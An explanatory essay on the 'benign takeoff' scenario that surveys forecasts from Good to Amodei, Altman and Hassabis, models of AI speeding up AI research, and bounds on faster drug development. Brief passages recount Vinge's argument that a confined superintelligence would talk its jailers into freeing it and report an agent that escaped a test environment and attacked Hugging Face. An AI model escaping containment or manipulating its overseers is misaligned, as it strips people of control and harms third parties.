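# Fast and beneficial AI transformation as a forecasting scenario

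## What the scenario claims and who has put it forward

A benign takeoff is a fast rise in AI capability after which people are far better off and still govern themselves. Those who expect one think that AI will soon do much of the world's research, and that medicine, science and living standards would then advance as far in a few years as they otherwise would in decades. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have described versions of this future. They rarely use the term "benign takeoff" and speak instead of the singularity, radical abundance, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

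Anyone who forecasts a benign takeoff makes three claims at once. AI causes the change. The change takes years and not generations. People end up better off, and they still run their own affairs. It is possible to accept one of these and doubt the next, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(benign takeoff) = P(AI causes a large change) × P(the change takes years, given that AI causes it) × P(people end up better off and self-governing, given a fast change caused by AI)

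For illustration, someone who assigned the three factors probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50% would give the scenario a 20% chance, even though each factor is at least 50% likely.

The word "self-governing" means that a fast change can help people live longer and still not count as a benign takeoff. For example, AI might cure most diseases, but a handful of officials or company heads might then use it to rule everyone else permanently. A catastrophic takeoff is a fast rise in AI capability that ends in human extinction or in permanent loss of human control. The example doesn't quite fit that definition either, because some humans are still in control. The bad column of this table therefore includes other outcomes as well as catastrophic takeoffs.

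| | People end up better off and self-governing | People end up worse off, powerless or dead |
|---|---|---|
| **Change within years** | Benign takeoff | Catastrophic takeoff; also lasting rule by the few people who command the AI |
| **Change over generations** | Gradual improvement, as with electricity or antibiotics | Gradual decline, in which people lose influence over decades without any sharp break |

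Economists look for signs of a fast AI transformation in output figures. They call growth explosive when world output grows far faster than it ever has, and often set the threshold at 30% a year or more. A fast and beneficial transformation could in principle happen without explosive growth, since cheap cures for common diseases would change lives much more than they would change measured output.

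### From Good's "last invention" to Kurzweil's dates

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

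Good made the argument more precise in his better-known paper, which many writers date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each round of progress comes faster than the last. After the first such machine, people would never have to invent anything again, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

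Researchers now study that proviso in a field of its own, alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Popular retellings tend to omit the proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence just before the word "provided". The same collection includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He seems to have changed his mind. According to You On AI's *I. J. Good*, a secondary account, he later replaced "survival" with "extinction".

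In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, now its usual name, because he expected existing models of the future to stop working at that point. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

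Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail because a mind thinking a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Strict built-in rules would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favor. He expected legal bans to fail because of competition too, since they only ensure that somebody else gets the technology first.

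Vinge did sketch a good ending, in which humans would become their own successors and lifespans would have no clear limit. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated benignly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters. But people who only appear to be in charge are not governing themselves, so for them Vinge's best case falls short of a benign takeoff.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was more optimistic and more exact about dates. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a near-merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He extrapolates the exponential growth of computing power and infers what it will make possible. How well that growth predicts progress in other fields, such as medicine, is a separate question.

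In the 1990s, while still a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted the singularity as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help bring it about. Within a few years he had concluded that an intelligence explosion would not go well by default. The institute turned to what he called "friendly AI", meaning AI that its builders design from the outset to be good for people. He still accepted Good's account of how an intelligence explosion would happen, but came to think that Good's proviso would be the hard part.

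### Amodei's "powerful AI"

The fullest recent account from the head of an AI company is an essay of October 2024 by Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic. He dislikes the usual term AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board), which he finds vague and full of hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He gives it six properties:

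- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming, engineering and writing. It can prove open theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, with more skill than the ablest humans.
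- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
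- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, with some groups perhaps specially trained for particular work.

A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do about ten million person-years of thinking in a year. At a hundred times human speed, they would do about a hundred million. These figures count only thinking, and faster thinking would not shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

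Amodei rejects an instant singularity, in which AI improves itself and solves every scientific and engineering problem within days, because somebody has to build the hardware and run the biological experiments, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that smarter-than-human AI would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly, a worry he credits to careful thinkers such as the economist Tyler Cowen. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyze data.

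Between the extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He asks how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, and what else then limits progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems cannot be predicted far ahead, even with enormous computers. Laws, habits and governments slow the spread of inventions that already work, with examples ranging from nuclear power to elevators. Physical law sets the final limit. Each of these is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

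Some bottlenecks may ease with time. A clever enough researcher might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help redesign clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects progress to start slowly and speed up as AI finds ways around obstacles. He guesses that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he says is probably close to the fastest change a society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

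The weakest part of Amodei's argument is an assumption in a footnote. He grants that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but assumes the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because the same bottlenecks will limit it. That is persuasive for drug trials but less so for AI research, where many experiments run on computers. If AI keeps improving quickly, then a few years into his 5-to-10-year period it will be more capable than the AI he defined, and both the benefits and the dangers could exceed his estimates.

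*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, repeats this definition from his hopeful essay.

### What proponents expect, and by when

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already started. He writes of superintelligence, which here means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. He describes several loops that feed each other. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more datacenters. Enough robots could build more robots and the factories that supply them.

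In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman expects the transformation to feel gentle to the people living through it. He argues that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, that people get used to each advance in turn, and that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. He acknowledges that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

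In July 2026 Altman told an interviewer, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and that neither had happened. He said the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman and Jackson partly mean different things by "singularity". If it is a smooth curve along which life still feels normal, almost any new capability can count as evidence for it, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

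Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who heads Google DeepMind, has said that "if everything goes well", there should be an era of radical abundance (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 he predicted a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, after a turbulent transition, with personalized treatments, cures for major diseases and new energy sources (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*).

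Hassabis also says AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. Taken literally, that means a hundred times as much change per year. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, but says it still requires several major advances, such as continuous learning and long-term planning. He repeated the comparison at Stanford in June 2026, where, according to McDowell (2026), he placed the present in "the foothills of the singularity".

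Kurzweil still predicts AGI in 2029, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He has also added a date for "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy for each year that passes. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his 2024 book put it at 2030, while MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* gives roughly 2032.

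| Proponent | What he expects | By when | Condition he attaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 | "If everything goes right" |
| Altman | AI that reaches novel insights; robots that do real-world tasks; abundant intelligence and energy | 2026 (likely); 2027 (possibly); the 2030s | Solve alignment, then spread access widely |
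| Hassabis, in Lichtenberg and Fortune | A golden era of discovery, with medicine transformed | About 2036 to 2041, counting from his February 2026 interview | "If everything goes well" |
| Kurzweil, in TeamDay, MIT and Quiroz-Gutierrez | AGI; longevity escape velocity; humans and computers merge | 2029; about 2032; 2045 | None in these accounts |

The predicted dates are further apart than they look because they aren't all set in the same way. Kurzweil and Altman name calendar years, so anyone can check their predictions. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so if that takes until 2040, nobody could show he was wrong before 2050.

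Three of these four men also run companies that build the technology. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up its benefits, and gives this as one reason he had said little about the benefits before. Running these companies gives the three men early knowledge of what AI can do, but no special knowledge of clinical trials or politics, on which much of the scenario depends.

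### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen. It needs a date and a probability, or at least a word such as "likely", and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is one detailed path through the future. Its author may think it improbable and still find it useful, because working out the details exposes steps that a general forecast skips. But each added detail makes the exact path less likely. Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have about a 35% chance of all happening. A recommendation is a statement about what people should do, and events cannot prove it wrong in the same way, since people may ignore it.

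Some works are plainly one of the three. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) includes a short story that tries to imagine a positive singularity, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, labels fiction. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a narrative scenario with a good and a bad ending. Good was arguing for acceleration, meaning policy or private action meant to speed up AI development, when he wrote that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early. Hassabis, who told his Stanford audience that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories, recommends regulation, or binding rules on how companies develop, release or use AI. Others recommend pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement or by law.

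The best-known visions mix all three, often within a page. Altman's lines about 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. His "best path forward", in which developers solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, is a recommendation, though a quick reader could mistake it for a forecast. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, describes the essay as meant "to inform and also persuade", and says the persuasion begins with the title. The AI commentator Zvi is harsher in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanks Altman for publishing the essay and finds much in it that is good, but objects that it presents a plan that depends on solving alignment in the tone of a forecast, and that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, in Zvi's view, the default is that it will not be.

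Amodei separates his predictions from his hopes more clearly, and his confidence falls as he moves from biology to economic growth to democracy. On biology he offers a "basic prediction". He describes economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries as a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for, and warns that it will not happen by default. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI favors democracy, and says that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Instead of forecasting that outcome, he recommends a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and shares the benefits with countries that join it.

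## How AI could speed up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that can design a better machine. In an AI company today, that design work happens in a cycle. A researcher thinks of a better training method, writes the code and tests the idea by training small models on the company's chips. Most ideas fail, but engineers build the ones that work into the next large model, which then does more with the same chips. If the new model can take over some of the coding, testing or thinking, more research effort goes into the next cycle than the last.

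AI researchers have used AI tools for years, which is a weak version of this loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question: whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up with no extra people or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

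### The feedback equation

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how whole economies grow. For AI, the quantity of interest is software efficiency, A. If a new training method reaches the same level of ability with half the computing, A has doubled. The equation is:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. At λ = 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises. With both values, a company of human researchers would need 78% more effort after each doubling to maintain its growth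 rate.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, derives a rule for how long successive doublings take. In this simple case, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

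Here is an example in which the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 0.5:

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 6 months | about 90 months |
| 0.5 | The same length | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.4 | 7% longer | 22 months | about 167 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024 in every row, but the rows differ more as time goes on. At λ = 0.6, the equation implies infinitely many more doublings in the 90 months after the tenth, while at λ = 0.4 it implies that progress keeps slowing forever.

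The best estimates are close to the dividing line. When progress is steady, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, as in the middle row. Davidson and Houlden adjust their own ratio for limited hardware and for AI becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run. Their median is 1.2, as in the top row, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

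The starting speed also matters, and the example sets it rather low. Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a human. They guess that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. If efficiency now triples each year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, and an eightfold speed-up would cut that to a little under one month. Ten doublings, or about six years of software progress at the current pace, would then take about 7 months at λ = 0.6 and 13 months at λ = 0.4, even though each doubling at λ = 0.4 would take longer than the last.

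Their full simulation gives roughly a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has built or to check that it is safe.

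### Limited hardware and slow experiments

An AI company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to test ideas, so a million new AI researchers would all have to share the company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other development work, and only 10% on the final training runs of the models it released.

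Davidson and Houlden handle this by splitting research effort into thinking, L, and computing for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here α (alpha) is the weight of thinking. If C stays fixed, progress accelerates only if the exponent λ × α, rather than λ alone, is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, that requires α to be above 0.83.

Economists often estimate weights like α from spending, on the theory that a sensible company spends most on whatever helps most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If α were a third, 900 times as much thinking would make research only about 4 times as fast, and each doubling would take 23% longer than the last. Ten doublings would take about five years, compared with a little over six at the recent pace, so the "explosion" would be hard to notice. The recent pace,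 however, has depended on companies continually adding staff and chips.

I would be wrong to treat a third as a measurement, though.

Today's spending reflects a world in which skilled thinking is scarce and expensive, and cleverer researchers may learn more from each experiment. But the formula could also overstate the loop, because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing chips, even if each missing chip takes more thinking to replace than the last. If the two work more like Amodei's pilots and planes, extra thinking soon stops helping at all. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how well thinking can replace chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the one study that tried to measure this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

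Experiments take time as well as chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the effect of the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. A company has to finish training a model before the model can help with anything, but the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. If each trip round the loop takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite, however large the gains become.

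Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by some date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

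Generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train large models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord thinks those gains would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

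*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5% automation in other research sectors, and gets a singularity within six years. Part of that result comes from a separate loop in which economic growth pays for more research. If Ord is right, the model must stop being accurate by that date at the latest. Progress could still be extremely fast before then. Even a tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

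AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two stages whose computing needs add together. If each stage uses half the computing and AI reduces one stage's share to almost nothing, total efficiency only about doubles, and the other stage then limits further gains. They call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little computing, as with making code run faster, and less where testing an idea takes a large training run.

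### How much of the research AI does now

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

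Longer time horizons suggest that AI can take on bigger pieces of research. But Ord compares the measure to the time a machine runs between breakdowns. A model that never failed on METR's kind of task would have an infinite horizon, even if it were poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That is a large change in six months, even though people still supervise the work. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads does not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast.

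In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

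Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do research without a person choosing the next step. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and companies have since released stronger models, but this is still the most useful evidence here on autonomous research because people who knew the problems well judged the finished work.

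Anthropic's own evidence on research judgment is more favorable. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in one comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This result is consistent with the rejection of the two papers, because making one good decision is easier than carrying a whole project to a sound conclusion.

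Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely by source. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive, according to the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also note that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but a company can merge much more code without learning much more about AI.

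### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues turn this evidence into a test of whether progress will slow. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the ratio of λ to β is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing. That requires about 15% more research productivity per point.

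The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point raised it by about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise more than elevenfold to reach the threshold. The METR survey's figure of 1.4 to 2 times, used in place of Anthropic's fourfold figure, would give a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. On these numbers, the loop does not yet sustain itself.

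Both figures behind that conclusion are uncertain, the 15% more so than the 9%. The 9% is probably too high, because it rests on self-reports and treats help with human tasks as help with research as a whole. The 15% assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the same paper lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all the stages of building a model. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 15% could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the threshold should be higher.

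The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. On Ord's account, no measurement over a short period can settle what happens later, because returns could strengthen or weaken. He suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

Another way to check for acceleration is to look at results instead of inputs. *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, does this and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index has risen at a fairly even rate. A September 2026 update puts the increase at about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the leading score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A strong feedback loop should have made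 the index rise noticeably faster by now.

AI could be contributing to research even if the rate of progress is steady, because ideas may be getting harder to find, with AI making up the difference. But companies were also adding chips and staff over the same period, and a self-sustaining loop would have to work without those additions. The most reasonable reading is that AI already does a large amount of research work but has not yet visibly sped up overall progress, and that the loop could become self-sustaining before anyone has good enough data to notice.

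If AI speeds up AI research, invention could also speed up in many fields outside AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though they think fields that depend on slow experiments would speed up less. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Penicillin and the atomic bomb would both arrive in that decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

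The values of λ, β and α in the feedback equation affect whether the change takes years or generations, but the equation doesn't distinguish beneficial uses of AI from harmful ones. A company with a thousand times today's software efficiency could use the same chips to run vast numbers of AI medical researchers or AI hackers. Ord worries that the loop would speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or public understanding, which is one reason some people want to slow automated research down. Whether people end up better off and still govern themselves depends on how they use the AI and whether they can control it.

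## How much faster science and medicine could go

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on his view that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made roughly once a year, which are often tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which lets scientists edit any gene they choose; CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack cancer; genome sequencing; and mRNA vaccines. He believes powerful AI could find such tools at least ten times as often, and that most of the rest of medicine would follow from them.

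He bases his view that talent is the scarce ingredient mostly on history. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small ones that nobody expected much from, so money alone doesn't explain their success. Because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, separate teams could pursue them at once.

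Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s knew many odd facts about bacteria and could not easily tell which would matter. People who make several big discoveries may also have better laboratories and more students than their colleagues, and AI would not automatically have either.

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that the AI would only analyze data.

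### Marginal returns to intelligence

The extra progress that a little more intelligence brings, which Amodei calls the marginal return to intelligence, varies from one research step to the next. If a dish of cells takes two weeks to grow, a biologist who is twice as clever still waits two weeks, but might save a month by designing one experiment that does the work of three.

His five limiting factors, or bottlenecks, apply to biology as follows:

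| Limiting factor | In biology | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years | Many experiments at once; fewer rounds of each |
| Need for data | Scientists have plenty of data, but little that isolates one effect from thousands of others | Better measuring tools |
| Intrinsic complexity | The parts of the body's chemistry interact so much that changing one has unpredictable effects | Tools that act on a single gene or type of cell |
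| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials, and trials involve a lot of bureaucracy | Better trial design; drugs with larger effects |
| Physical laws | Computing needs a minimum of energy, which limits simulations of cells | Nothing |

These limits make him very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones have produced results. A project that needs five consecutive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting four months, takes 20 months even if a million AI systems work on it. But a thousand such projects could run at the same time, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

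His main predictions for those 5 to 10 years are:

- Doctors can reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers may persist.
- Embryo screening prevents most genetic disease, and a safer descendant of CRISPR cures most of it in people already alive.
- Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease, though reversing existing damage may be very hard.
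- Treatments for diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune diseases improve greatly.
- Most mental illness becomes curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction.
- People gain much more control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.
- The human lifespan doubles, to about 150 years.

Amodei says he used no rigorous method to make the list, and some items go beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years, longer than the century of progress he predicts.

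The lifespan prediction has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, and he calls another doubling "on trend". But as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, while reaching 150 would require slowing aging. Drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% are some evidence that this is possible. He admits that even if scientists succeeded within the decade, they might not know it by then.

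### Counting research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of "a century in a decade" on total research effort rather than particular discoveries. Using an equation like the one for AI research, they calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year.

A rough check gives a similar figure. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or about 50-fold over an ordinary century. Doing the same research in a tenth of the time takes at least ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would have to reach at least 500 times its starting level. Duplicated work raises the requirement, to about 2,300 times if λ were 0.6, the value in the earlier example about AI research.

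MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more research effort than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after it matches human effort, for a total increase of about 10 million-fold. They then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which AI would still exceed by a factor of 1,000. But this allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a slow experiment, which is not true of some experiments.

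Their century of progress is also an average over all fields. They point out that it could arrive with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced far enough. This makes their claim easier to defend than Amodei's, but it also means they could be right even if patients benefit little.

### A drug that takes twelve years

The industry group PhRMA estimates that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Suppose one drug takes 12 years, 5 for discovery and 7 for trials and approval.

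That split is an illustration, but current figures are close to it. It usually takes 3 to 5 years to get from choosing a target in the body to naming a candidate drug, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Phase 1 trials, which test safety, take several months, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, takes up to 2 years. Phase 3, which tests it on 300 to 3,000 patients, takes 1 to 4 years. At the upper ends, the three phases add up to about six and a half years, and the FDA then has to review the results.

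The total time is:

total = (discovery time ÷ discovery speed-up) + trial time

| What changes | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1× |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 years | 1.6× |
| Only trials change, and take one year | 5 | 1 | 6 years | 2× |
| Discovery is ten times faster and trials twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 years | 3× |
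| Discovery is ten times faster and trials take one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 years | 8× |

Even instant discovery would leave 7 years. To get close to a tenfold speed-up for each drug, AI has to shorten the trials.

Amodei thinks clinical trials can go faster, because he blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to find out whether it is worth taking. He expects AI to design drugs that work much better, and thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for such drugs.

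Statistics support him on the size of trials. A common approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ (sigma) is how much patients' results naturally vary, and δ (delta) is the average difference the drug makes. If δ is a fifth of σ, each group needs about 400 patients. If δ equals σ, 16 are enough, so a drug with five times the effect needs a twenty-fifth as many patients.

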